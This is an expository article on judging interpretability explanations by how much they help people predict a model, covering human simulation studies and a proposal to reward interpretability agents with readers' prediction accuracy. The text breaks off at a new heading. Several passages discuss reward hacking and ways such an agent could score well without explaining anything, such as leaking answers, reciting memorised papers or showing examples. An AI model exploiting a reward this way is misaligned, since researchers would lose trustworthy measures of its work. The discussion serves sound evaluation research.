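# Rewarding interpretability agents for explanations that help people predict a model

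## Testing an explanation by what it lets people predict

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out what a model has learned and why it behaves as it does. Developers choose how a model learns, but they do not write the rules it ends up following, so someone has to work those rules out afterwards and explain them in a form people can use. The explanation may be a few highlighted words, a table of weights, a paragraph of English or a diagram of the model's internal parts.

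Explanations of a model's behaviour are hard to judge because the true causes of that behaviour are usually unknown, so nobody can check an explanation against them (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026, *Would this change your answer?*). But people can use an explanation to predict what the model will do, then check whether they were right. A *predictive-utility test* scores an explanation by how much it improves somebody's predictions of the model, or their corrections of its mistakes. Researchers have recently begun to give interpretability work to AI systems, which raises the question of whether the same score could be used to train those systems.

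### One test item

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran such tests with 32 undergraduates. One item concerned a small neural network that sorts film reviews into positive and negative:

- **Input:** "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two."
- **The model's output:** positive.
- **Explanation:** "funny" and "moment" push the output towards positive (their weights come to 1.04 with the starting value included), and "sucks" pulls it the other way (−0.23).
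- **Edited input:** "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two."
- **Question:** what will the model output now?

A student who uses the explanation can reason that the two positive words are still there and that "bothers" is a close substitute for "sucks", so the output should stay positive. It did. Before seeing an explanation, students got this item right in three of six responses; afterwards, in five of six. (Some of them saw the weights above, which come from LIME, a method that fits a simple weighted sum to the model's behaviour around one input. Others saw a similar review that the model had stored as a typical case.)

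The film classifier is the *target model*, the model whose behaviour is being explained. LIME is the *explainer*, which is whatever produces the explanation. An explainer can be an algorithm, another AI system, or the target model itself when a user asks it for its reasons. The student is the *reader*. In many recent experiments, a language model replaces the student and makes the predictions as a *simulated reader*.

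The item is an example of *counterfactual simulation*, in which the reader sees an input and its output, then predicts whether and how an edit to the input will change the output. In *forward simulation*, the reader predicts the output for a new input. Hase and Bansal tested forward simulation in four phases. Students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, predicted the outputs for new inputs, studied the same 16 examples with explanations added, and then predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. In both versions, the correct answer is the model's actual output, even when that output is wrong, so the reader should predict "positive" if the classifier will label a scathing review positive.

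### The gain over a baseline

*Simulatability* is the accuracy with which a reader can predict the target model's outputs. The quantity of interest is usually the *simulatability gain*:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

On the film review, the gain is 5/6 − 3/6, or 33 percentage points, though six responses are far too few to conclude anything. Suppose instead that readers make 100 predictions and get 70 right without explanations and 79 right with them, a gain of 9 points. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) also divides the gain by the largest possible gain, which here is 9/30, or 30%. This makes easy and hard tests more comparable, but the result becomes unstable when readers are right almost every time without explanations.

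An explanation can make predictions worse. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) includes an example in which a simulated reader had to predict how a model would answer a question about who was thought to have killed Tugh Temür. Without an explanation, the simulated reader correctly predicted "El Temür". When given the step-by-step reasoning the model had written for an earlier question, it wrongly predicted that the model would decline to answer.

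The subtraction is necessary because readers can predict a good deal without any explanation. They already understand film reviews, for example, and *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) points out how hard it is to make people predict from the explanation and not from their knowledge of the world. Before seeing any explanation, Hase and Bansal's students predicted correctly about 63% of the time on film reviews and about 71% of the time on income records. An experimenter who measured accuracy only after showing the explanations would have credited them with all of this.

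Even with a baseline, the choice of test items can distort the results. If the target model is usually right, a reader can score well by solving the task and ignoring the model. Hase and Bansal therefore drew their items from a set of inputs on which the model was wrong half the time. Another problem is *label leakage*, where an explanation reveals the answer to a test item without explaining why the model behaves as it does. LIME's output includes the probability that the model assigns to its answer, so a reader tested on the same input that LIME explained can copy the answer. Hase and Bansal used separate inputs for explanations and tests, unlike three earlier studies they identified.

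Edits can also stray too far from the original. Mayne and colleagues discuss a case in which a model's explanation is that a hummingbird weighs more than a pea. The test question is then whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, the reader has to know the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight, which the explanation doesn't give.

### Convincing, true and useful

Three properties of explanations are easy to confuse. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation seems to people, whether or not it is true of the model. *Faithfulness* is how well it matches what drives the model's behaviour. *Predictive utility*, which the gain measures, is how much it helps people predict that behaviour. An explanation can have any one of these properties and lack another.

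Mayne and colleagues give an example of an explanation that was clear and plausible but did not help readers predict the model. They presented OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight on, and explained that since the numbers were equal it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the sexes of the pedestrians, the model swerved. All five language models that served as readers had predicted its choice wrongly.

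An explanation can also be accurate without helping people predict the model. In another of Hase and Bansal's items, the classifier rated a review of "a bittersweet film" as positive. Anchor, a method that looks for rules that hold with high probability, produced a rule whose only condition was that the review contains the word "bittersweet". The edit replaced that word with "teary" and made other changes, and the classifier rated the new version as negative. The rule applies only to reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it couldn't help the reader predict the output for the edited review.

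The reverse case, where an explanation is useful for prediction but not faithful to the model, matters most for anyone who wants to use prediction as a score. Hong and Roth gave simulated readers the step-by-step reasoning that Llama-3-8B had written about a passage of text. This reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers to further questions on the passage by 24 points, and predictions of other models' answers by 18 points on average. Llama's reasoning cannot describe what drives a different model, so most of its value seems to have come from information about the passage, which would help anyone answer the questions.

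Fluent wording helped little in the same experiments. A plain template that quoted the most influential sentence raised exact-match accuracy by 10 to 17 points, depending on the target model. When a language model rewrote the top-ranked evidence as smooth prose, the gain was about 2 points. People, too, often get little help from explanations they find convincing. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) see a related problem in research practice, where researchers often show that their explanations are easy to understand but pay less attention to whether they are faithful, which rewards persuasive explanations.

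### Three levels of evaluation

The two simulation tests come from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that evaluation in the field relied on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed sorting evaluations into three levels.

*Application-grounded* evaluation tests explanations with real users doing a real task, which gives the strongest evidence but is also the most expensive method. If a model is meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, researchers should have doctors make diagnoses with it and check whether the explanations help them find more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by other humans would have helped.

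*Human-grounded* evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task so that members of the public can take part. It includes forward simulation, counterfactual simulation, and a test in which people pick the better of two explanations, although that last test measures plausibility. The counterfactual test originally asked people what they would have to change in an input to get a given output. Hase and Bansal instead supplied the edit and asked people to predict the output, because it is easier to collect many predictions than many inventive edits.

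*Functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people. It measures a formal property, such as how few features an explanation uses, as a proxy for quality. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this most appropriate once experiments with people had shown that the proxy was reliable. Testing explanations on a simulated reader is functionally-grounded evaluation, however closely the reader's answers resemble a person's.

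### An interpretability agent at work

An *interpretability agent* is an AI system that runs its own experiments on a target model and writes explanations of what it finds. According to Barez and colleagues, such agents can use most of the field's methods as software tools. One of these is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a network that splits a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers or language models then label these features in words. An agent can also work from behaviour alone, by writing prompts and studying the outputs.

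In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 to analyse *circuits*, the groups of internal components that carry out a particular task in a language model. In one task, GPT-2 small has to complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The researchers told the agent which components took part, and the agent had to say what each one did.

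One component was head 9.9, an attention head, which draws information from earlier words in the text to the current one. The agent's first measurements showed that at the final "to", the head drew mostly on the person who was not giving. In a sentence where Gregory gave something, 81% of its attention went to Joseph. The agent formed five hypotheses. For example, the head might track recipients of gifts, anyone who is not acting, or just names in a certain position. To distinguish between these hypotheses, the agent wrote new sentences with "talked to" in place of giving, with the names in the opposite order, and with a third person present. It also used *activation patching*, which replaces a component's output with its output from a different sentence to see whether the model's prediction changes.

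The agent concluded that the head finds the name of the person who is not acting and makes it more likely to be the next word. This is close to the published account, which calls it a "name mover" head. The agent also wrote that the specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", which none of its experiments had tested.

### Why agreement with experts misled

Haklay and colleagues scored the agent against six circuit analyses published by human researchers. A second language model, GPT-5, matched each of the agent's explanations to one of the human descriptions for that circuit, and the score was the share of correct matches. The agent looked competitive, but a simpler system, in which the same Claude model interpreted a fixed batch of results in a single pass, did about as well. The agent made an average of 14 tool calls per component but had no consistent advantage on this measure.

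Closer inspection gave several reasons to distrust the score. Some of the expert accounts were incomplete. One paper had described head 2.6 of the model Pythia-160M as a "previous-token" head, one that attends to the word just before the current one, but the agent's experiments did not consistently support this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent could lose marks for reporting this.

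Claude's memory of published work was another problem. When the researchers asked it about the Mary-and-John circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed the heads and their roles from the published paper. This was not apparent in the agent's ordinary runs, where Claude never mentioned recognising the task, most of its explanations avoided the paper's vocabulary, and its answers contained mistakes. GPT-5, the judge, also remembered the circuit. On another task, Claude said it did not know the published findings but still guessed an account broadly like them. Few circuits have been studied well and there are only a few likely roles for their parts, so an informed guess can come close to the published findings.

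The researchers then tested how far the agent relied on evidence by mixing scrambled data into its experimental results. The scores barely moved until the scrambled share passed 70%, then fell sharply, so memory cannot account for all of the agent's performance. Below 70%, either the agent was filling the gaps from memory or it could still see the pattern through the noise, and the test cannot distinguish between the two.

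As an alternative, Haklay and colleagues swapped the weights of pairs of heads. If two heads do the same job, the swap should hardly affect the model's output. This test doesn't need an expert's account, but it measures how well the agent groups the heads, not whether the agent's descriptions would teach a person anything.

### Paying the agent for its readers' predictions

In reinforcement learning, a system produces several outputs, a scoring procedure gives each a number, called the *reward*, and the training algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) sample a group of candidate explanations from a model and reward each according to how well it predicts the model's behaviour. If four candidates score 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, training makes the first more likely and the last less likely. Because the algorithm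 has access only to the scores and not to what the designers wanted, a system can learn to score well without doing what the reward was meant to measure, which is called *reward hacking*.

The proposal is to reward an interpretability agent according to how well readers predict the target model after reading the agent's explanation. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a December 2025 post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, states it clearly. The post accompanied *Predictive Concept Decoders*, a paper by Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025). In that paper's system, an encoder compresses a model's internal activity into a short list of concepts, and a decoder answers questions about the model's behaviour from that list alone. The post argues that if a person took the decoder's place, training would directly optimise the concepts to help a human. More generally, it suggests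 "an explicit reward term that tracks human performance given assistant responses", and allows that another language model could approximate the human.

One round of training might work as follows. The agent investigates a target model and writes several candidate explanations. Each candidate goes to different readers, and all the readers predict the model's behaviour on the same inputs, which the agent has not seen. The experimenters then run the model on those inputs. Each candidate's reward is its readers' accuracy minus the accuracy of readers who had no explanation. That baseline is the same for every candidate, so it does not affect which ones training favours, but the experimenters need it to tell whether the agent's explanations help at all.

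Such a reward would avoid some of the problems with expert agreement. A reader who trusted the "previous-token" label for head 2.6 and always predicted the previous token would have been wrong in 58% of the texts that Haklay and colleagues checked. The label would therefore have received little reward, whoever had published it. An agent that recited a paper from memory would be rewarded only to the extent that the paper helped readers predict the model. But anything else that raises accuracy would also be rewarded, including leaked answers and general information about the task. The post covers the idea in one sentence and does not specify who the readers should be, which inputs they should make predictions on or how many predictions a usable reward would require.

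## Simulation studies with people: which explanations helped, and what users thought helped

A reward based on readers' predictions can work only if explanations can improve those predictions. Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation and found a clear improvement in only two cases. Later studies, with other models and readers, found that explanations help on only some tasks, and that people are often poor judges of which explanations helped them.

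### Five explainers and two kinds of data

Besides the film classifier, which worked on a dataset of 10,662 review sentences, Hase and Bansal tested a second network on tabular data. From the records of 15,682 people, it predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. Both networks were right a little over 80% of the time. The five explainers were:

- LIME, which listed five words or attributes and a weight for each.
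- Anchor, which gave a rule for the output.
- Prototype, which showed the most similar case the model had stored, with up to six features that mattered to the match.
- Decision Boundary, which changed the input one feature at a time until the output flipped, and showed the last few steps.
- Composite, which combined the other four.

Unlike the other methods, Prototype is itself a classifier. It labels an input by finding the nearest stored case, so the students who used it were predicting a different target model from everyone else.

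All 32 students had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, and they had to pass a screening test on their explanation method. The researchers randomly assigned each student to one dataset and one explainer, and ten students came back for a second combination. The study included 39 sessions and 2,166 predictions, with about four sessions for each of the ten combinations.

About half the predictions came from the four-phase forward test. The rest came from the counterfactual test, which had two rounds. In the first round, students saw up to 32 inputs, each with its correct label, the model's output and an edited version of the input, and predicted the model's output for the edited version. In the second round, they repeated the task on the same items with an explanation of the model's output on the original input.

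### What the four controls prevent

Hase and Bansal were the first to combine four precautions in one simulation test. One was to keep explained inputs separate from test inputs, which prevents label leakage. Their counterfactual test showed an original input beside an edited version, but they explained only the original and asked about the edited version.

In the forward test, the baseline was measured after students had studied the examples, so the gain excludes what they learned just from seeing the model's behavior.

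The researchers also balanced the items so that correct positives, false positives, correct negatives and false negatives appeared equally often. A student who judged every review perfectly but ignored the model would therefore score 50%. Half of the edits changed the model's output, so always answering "no change" would also score 50%.

The last precaution was to require an answer on every item. An earlier test by the inventors of LIME and Anchor let readers skip items, which favours explanations that are accurate but apply to very few inputs. Suppose a rule covers 5 reviews in 100. Readers who answer only those five, and get them right, score 100%. If they have to answer all 100 and guess the other 95, they can expect about 52%.

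The baseline still has a weakness, because every student made the unexplained predictions first and then the explained ones, on the same items. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, objected that people may improve because they have seen the material before. Such practice would inflate the apparent gains, so the objection weakens Hase and Bansal's two positive results more than their null ones.

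### Two clear gains in twenty comparisons

The table gives the change in accuracy after students saw explanations, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The two middle columns and the two right-hand columns divide the same predictions in different ways.

| Explainer | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
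| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

LIME raised accuracy on the income records by 11.25 points (p = .014), and Prototype raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by 9.53 points (p = .032). The p-value is the probability of a change at least as large as the one observed if the explanations had no effect. None of the other eighteen comparisons had a p-value below the usual threshold of .05. Showing students several explanations at once had no clear benefit.

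These intervals are so wide that even the positive results are imprecise. LIME's true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a gain of 2 points to a gain of 20 on the income records, and from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 11 on film reviews. LIME may therefore help on film reviews almost as much as it seemed to on the income records. The two estimates differ by about 10 points, with an interval of roughly ±13, so the experiment cannot establish that LIME works better on tables than on text.

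Twenty comparisons at the .05 threshold would produce one false positive on average if no explanation worked. Neither of the two gains would remain significant after a standard correction for even ten comparisons. The experiment can, however, rule out a very large effect on film reviews, where none of the intervals extends above 15 points. Hase and Bansal advise caution and note that some of the other methods may help by amounts they could not measure.

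Memory may have limited students' performance in the forward test, because they could not look at the 16 examples while predicting, and some reported struggling to remember what they had learned. Hase and Bansal suggest this may be why Prototype seemed to help only in the counterfactual test, where students could see the explanation while predicting.

### One item where explanations worked and one where they failed

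The review that began "Pretty much sucks" was one of the successes. LIME's weights showed that the positive words were still there after the edit. Prototype's explanation supported the same answer by showing a stored review, which called a film not great but "a perfectly acceptable widget", and marking "but" and "funny" as the words that mattered to the match. The edited review still had a complaint, a "but" and something funny, so a student could infer that it would stay close to the stored review and keep its positive label.

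The example where explanations failed was the "bittersweet" review, which was edited from "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" to "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events". The model's output changed from positive to negative, but only 7 of 13 responses predicted this after an explanation, and no explainer improved on its baseline.

Anchor's rule no longer applied once the word "bittersweet" was gone, and the other methods also failed. LIME gave five words with weights below 0.04 and a starting value of 0.91. Three of those words had changed, but a student who trusted the weights would conclude that changing them could not flip the output. Decision Boundary showed a different edit that did flip the output, using the words "sappy", "link" and "unique", but the student still had to guess whether "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid" would have the same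 effect. Prototype showed a review of another film and marked no words as important.

Hase and Bansal conclude that explanations need to separate what is *sufficient* for an output from what is *necessary* for it. Anchor's rule described a sufficient condition, but a reader predicting the effect of an edit needs to know which parts of the input the output depends on.

### People's ratings were a poor guide

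Hase and Bansal also asked students to rate each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed them why the system "thought what it did". LIME and Composite got the highest average ratings on both datasets. Composite averaged 5.1 on the income records, even though the students' accuracy hardly changed. Prototype got the lowest average there, at 4.2, although it was the only method with a clear gain in the counterfactual test.

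To check whether ratings predicted accuracy on individual items, the researchers estimated how much more likely a student was to be right after rating an explanation 5 instead of 4. The estimate for film reviews ranged from 2.9 percentage points less likely to 5.2 points more likely, and the range for income records was almost identical. The researchers found no evidence that ratings predict accuracy, but the data do not exclude an increase of 5 percentage points per rating step, which would add up to a large difference over a seven-point scale.

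A later experiment found a sharper conflict between users' ratings and their accuracy. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, Xia and Roth, 2024) repeated the four-phase forward test on 36 students with a computer science background. The target models were detectors that judge whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a passage. Students who saw LIME explanations rated them more useful than other students rated Anchor or SHAP, a method that divides the credit for an output among the parts of the input. LIME scored highest on all three rating questions, including whether the explanation would help in the next round of predictions. But in that round, the LIME group's accuracy fell from 74% to 64% (p = .006). SHAP and Anchor produced small gains that could easily have been chance.

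An automatic check may explain why LIME misled the students. Schoenegger and colleagues ran the detectors on passages that mixed sentences by people and by ChatGPT. If a detector classified a passage as machine-written, the explainer's top-ranked word should have come from a ChatGPT sentence. SHAP passed this check 69% of the time and LIME 55%, which was no better than random rankings. The students were apparently learning from words that had little to do with the detectors' decisions. LIME also displayed only ten words, while SHAP scored every word in the passage, and the researchers suspect that this difference in length affected the results. Rewarding an agent for users' ratings would have taught it to write explanations like LIME's, which a reward based on users' predictions would have penalised.

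More recent findings are mostly similar. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) varied how often explanations were correct across groups of people. As correctness fell, people's prediction accuracy dropped faster than their ratings of the explanations. Answers to the five rating questions correlated strongly with one another (.65 to .83) but at most .24 with accuracy, which suggests that the ratings reflected a general impression of the explanation and little of what people had learned from it.

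Two experiments included "placebic" explanations, which have the form of an explanation but no useful content. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), explanations that people could act on improved their performance, but survey answers did not differ significantly among people who got actionable, placebic or no explanations. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), some ratings did track performance. People made fewer errors if they rated the explanations as having more explanatory power (r = −.32) or were more satisfied with their practice session (r = −.39), but satisfaction with the AI agent itself had no clear relation to errors. A correlation of −.32 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in errors, so ratings may contain some information when the question is specific enough, but they can't replace testing.

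### Watching the model taught people more than explanations did

Two years before Hase and Bansal's study, *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) reported a much larger test on a model that answers questions about photographs. The study recruited 280 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person saw one question, such as "What color is the umbrella?", paired with 100 different photographs. Some predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer, out of a thousand possibilities.

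The model's answers followed patterns that a person could learn. When asked the colour of the grass in a picture without grass, it gave the picture's dominant colour. It usually answered "no" to "Is it raining?", whatever the weather.

Some participants learned what the model had done after each of their first 50 predictions, then made 50 more without feedback. The feedback raised accuracy at predicting failures from 63% to about 76%, and at predicting the model's exact answer from 21% to 51%. Always guessing the model's most common answer to each question would have scored 31%, so participants had learned more than those common answers.

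Chandrasekaran and colleagues then added three kinds of explanation. The first was a chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers, with the answers hidden. The second showed which parts of the picture and which words of the question the model gave weight to. The third used Grad-CAM, which marks the regions of an image that contributed most to an output. None made a significant difference to people's accuracy, with or without feedback. In most conditions, people saw the explanation alongside the item they had to predict, a design that Hase and Bansal criticised for giving away answers. But leaked answers would have raised accuracy, so this flaw cannot explain the null result.

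An interpretability agent that gave readers fifty examples of the target model's behaviour and nothing else might therefore help them more than any of these explanations did. The agent could be rewarded for this without explaining anything, unless the readers in the comparison group also see examples.

### Letting people experiment on the model

People in these studies saw only what the researchers chose to show them. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) let 173 participants experiment for themselves. The target models distinguished genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People are right only about 60% of the time on this task, while the models were right almost 90%, so participants had few preconceptions to rely on.

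In each training round, participants guessed whether the model would call a review genuine or fake. They then saw the answer, with the most influential words highlighted, and had three minutes to rewrite the review to make the model less confident. The model's output and the highlights changed as they typed. On average, each participant saw the model's output on 225 different texts during the study. A test item without highlights followed every two training items, which reduced the memory problem that Hase and Bansal's students had reported.

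One of the models was *linear*, meaning it gives each word a fixed weight and adds up the weights. Researchers often regard such models as inherently interpretable. Participants who saw the model's actual weights as highlights predicted its output correctly 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% for those who saw no highlights and 50% for guessing. The other model was BERT, a neural language model that Google released in 2018. Participants predicted BERT's output correctly 57.1% of the time without explanations and between 55.7% and 60.5% of the time with four kinds of explanation, but none of these differences was significant.

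The results were different in the editing task. Arora and colleagues trained a linear model to imitate BERT, and showed one group the twenty words that this imitation most strongly associated with each class, along with highlights based on its weights. In the test rounds, when the words were no longer on screen, this group flipped BERT's output on 32% of reviews, compared with 12% for the group without explanations. Highlights from LIME and from Integrated Gradients, another method of scoring the parts of an input, did not help in the test rounds. People had not ignored them, since in every group shown highlights, well over 20% of the edits were to the most strongly highlighted fifth of the words.

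Arora and colleagues think that simulation is too hard a test for people who have seen only a few examples. A reader may learn that certain words push the output towards "fake", which is enough to manipulate the model. But predicting its output on a new review could require adding up the effects of a hundred words, which the reader may still be unable to do. A reward that counted only correct predictions of whole outputs would give the explanation no credit for what the reader learned. Asking how a particular edit would change the output would be more likely to detect this kind of knowledge.

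### Attribution maps on three image tasks

*Attribution maps*, also called heat maps, mark the parts of an image that mattered most to a model's output. Colin and colleagues tested six methods of making them, with 1,150 participants from Mechanical Turk. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for seven new images. The maps appeared only during study. Each person saw one kind of map or none, which avoided practice effects from repeating the same items. A control group saw maps that marked visually striking areas regardless of the model.

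The tasks gave three different results:

- Huskies and wolves. The model had learned to judge by the background, such as snow or grass. By the last session, people without maps predicted its output 63% of the time, and people with Grad-CAM maps 84%. Two other methods also gave significant gains.
- Leaves from two plant families that are hard for a layperson to tell apart. People without maps reached 79% and those with the better maps reached 82% to 86%. Three methods were significantly better than no map over the whole test, but only one of them, SmoothGrad, had also helped with the huskies.
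- Red foxes and kit foxes, where the model made many mistakes. No method helped. People without maps scored 59% in the last session, and people with Grad-CAM maps scored 54%.

The control group did slightly worse than people without maps on the two animal tasks and slightly better on the leaf task. So just having something extra to look at does not explain the gains.

Colin and colleagues found that neither standard faithfulness metrics nor visual complexity explained why the maps failed on foxes. Faithfulness metrics measure how far the model's score drops when someone removes the pixels that the map marks as important. The methods that did best on these metrics were among the least useful to people.

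The maps were less useful when the marked regions looked similar in the two classes. A map shows which region influenced the model, but not which property of that region mattered. When the map marks the snow around a husky, the location is enough, because anyone can see that the region is snow. When it marks a fox's ears, the reader still has to work out whether their length, shape or colour made the difference, and the ears of the two species look much alike. This account fits the results well, but it rests on only three tasks, which also differ in other ways. If it is right, an agent that explains in words has an advantage over a map, because it can name the property as well as the location.

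### Three readings of a null result

When an explanation doesn't improve people's predictions, it may have contained no useful information, readers may have been unable to use the information, or the experiment may have been too small to detect the benefit. The reward would be close to zero in all three cases, but the first requires a more informative explanation, the second a clearer one, and the third more readers.

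There is mathematical support for the idea that some explanations lack the necessary information. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods that are *complete* and *linear*, which include SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Completeness means that the scores of all the features add up to the difference between the model's output on this input and its average output on some set of baseline inputs:

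sum of scores = output on this input − average output on the baseline

Linearity means that if the model only adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's score depends on its own effect alone.

Suppose a model scores loan applicants on income alone. It gives 0 to the baseline applicant, who has no income, and 0.6 to an applicant who earns $40,000. Income is the only feature, so completeness fixes its attribution at 0.6. But the model's output might rise steadily past $40,000, or it might peak at $35,000 and be falling by $40,000. The explanation is the same in both cases, so the applicant can't learn from it whether earning a little more would raise their score.

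Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the problem is general. If the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for ordinary neural networks, someone who relies on the scores alone can't be sure of doing better than random guessing when predicting how the output will respond to a change in a feature. This is a worst-case result. It doesn't apply to linear models, for which most attribution methods give the right answer, or to readers who can draw on other knowledge, such as the examples they have studied. It does cover Integrated Gradients, one of the three methods that helped people with the leaves.

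Researchers can test whether an explanation contains the information people need by training a program to make the same predictions from the same material. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) proposes this as a way to screen explanations before running a study with people. Chandrasekaran and colleagues had earlier trained a small network to predict a model's failures. It was 65% accurate when given the question and ordinary image features, and 73% accurate when Grad-CAM maps replaced the image features. This suggests the maps contained useful information that people without feedback, who were right about 63% of the time, failed to extract. People with feedback were right about 76% of the time, so the maps may have had nothing to add for them. The network also learned from far more examples than any participant saw.

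Arora and colleagues' study of a linear model is further evidence that readers can fail to use the information they receive. The model's weights fully describe how it works, but people who saw weights during their training still predicted its outputs little better than chance. However, they saw only the weights of words in the reviews they studied.

The clearest case comes from *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023), in which 43 people with experience in machine learning were asked, among other things, which of two models was more likely to classify a given image correctly. One group saw artificial "oracle" maps, designed so that the highlighting always indicated the right answer. Participants weren't told the rule, but they had 32 examples to work it out from. This group chose correctly 76% of the time, against 68% for people with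 no explanation, and the difference was not significant. The interval around the 76% runs from 67% to 85%, so the group fell well short of the perfect score that the maps made possible.

Explanations may even have distracted people from simpler patterns. In a second task, participants predicted whether blurring part of an image would change the output of a model that detects buses and trains. If the model had found no bus or train in the original image, blurring never changed its answer. When Im and colleagues asked how the model worked, 83% of people with no explanation mentioned this pattern, compared with 13% of those who saw maps from two real methods. One person who saw these maps wrote that the model "looks for streaks of similar colour that form a pattern". The group with no explanation had only about six people, so the exact percentages are unreliable. But Chandrasekaran and colleagues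 noticed the same tendency in themselves when they tried out their own experiment and found it easy to "hallucinate patterns" in the explanations.

Sample size is a problem for Hase and Bansal and for Im and colleagues, whose intervals of about ten points either side could hide a useful gain. It is less of a problem for Arora and colleagues. They estimated the effect of LIME on people's predictions of BERT as zero, with an interval from −5.5 to +5.4 points, and the interval stayed below 9 points for every explanation they tested. On the fox images, about thirty people saw each kind of map, and none of the six groups did better overall than the people who saw no map. If small samples had hidden a general benefit, at least some of those groups should have done better.

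## Whether explanations help people catch and correct a model's mistakes

A reader can score perfectly on a simulation test without realising that any of the model's outputs are wrong. People who use a model at work usually see its output and must decide whether to accept it, so they need to know something about the correct answer as well as about the model. An explanation can help with one of these tasks and not the other.

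### Easier to predict, harder to correct

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, set people both tasks. In the first of four experiments, 1,250 people from Mechanical Turk estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York, most of them with the help of a model. The simplest version of the model used this formula:

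price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

One group saw the formula and another saw only its predictions. Two more groups used a version with eight features, and only one of them saw its workings. A fifth group had no model. The four groups with a model saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same rounded predictions, so any difference between them came from how the researchers presented the model.

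After ten practice apartments, participants worked through twelve more. For each one, they guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction, and then estimated the selling price themselves. The last two apartments had odd layouts. One, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model's formula gives $1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000, or about $1.5 million. This is far too high because the formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms.

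People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions. But on the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the workings of either version stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who could not (p = .003). The other odd apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model priced it at $1.19 million. Seeing the workings made no significant difference to how far people departed from the prediction for this apartment, but people with no model came closer to the true price than people who had one. On ordinary apartments, the model improved people's estimates, though copying its predictions would have improved them further. Seeing the two-feature formula did not make people follow the model more closely.

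A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, gave much the same results. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two causes. The numbers in the formula may have distracted people from the strange layout. People may also have anchored on their own guess about the model's prediction, which was still on the screen when they estimated the price. People who understood the formula guessed that the model would predict a high price, which it did. Those who could not see the formula often assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed too low, and this mistake may have helped them reach a more sensible price of their own.

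Two further experiments tested whether anchoring or distraction made people correct the model less when they could see its formula. In the first, about 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they heard of the model, then revised their estimates. Seeing the formula no longer affected their corrections. The last experiment dropped the guessing step and showed half of its 800 participants a red warning that an apartment's layout was unusual. People who saw the formula again corrected less when there was no warning (p < .001 for both unusual apartments), but the difference was no longer significant when there was one. Anchoring on a guess can't be the whole cause, since the effect came back when nobody had to guess first. Distraction fits the results better, although the researchers did not measure what people looked at.

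The formula did help Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues themselves work out which apartments the model would overprice. But they were looking for failures and could try any layout, whereas their participants saw one apartment at a time and had no particular reason to be suspicious. An interpretability agent could do that search and report, for example, that the model overprices apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. Such a report would work more like the red warning than like the formula.

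### Accepting right and wrong advice

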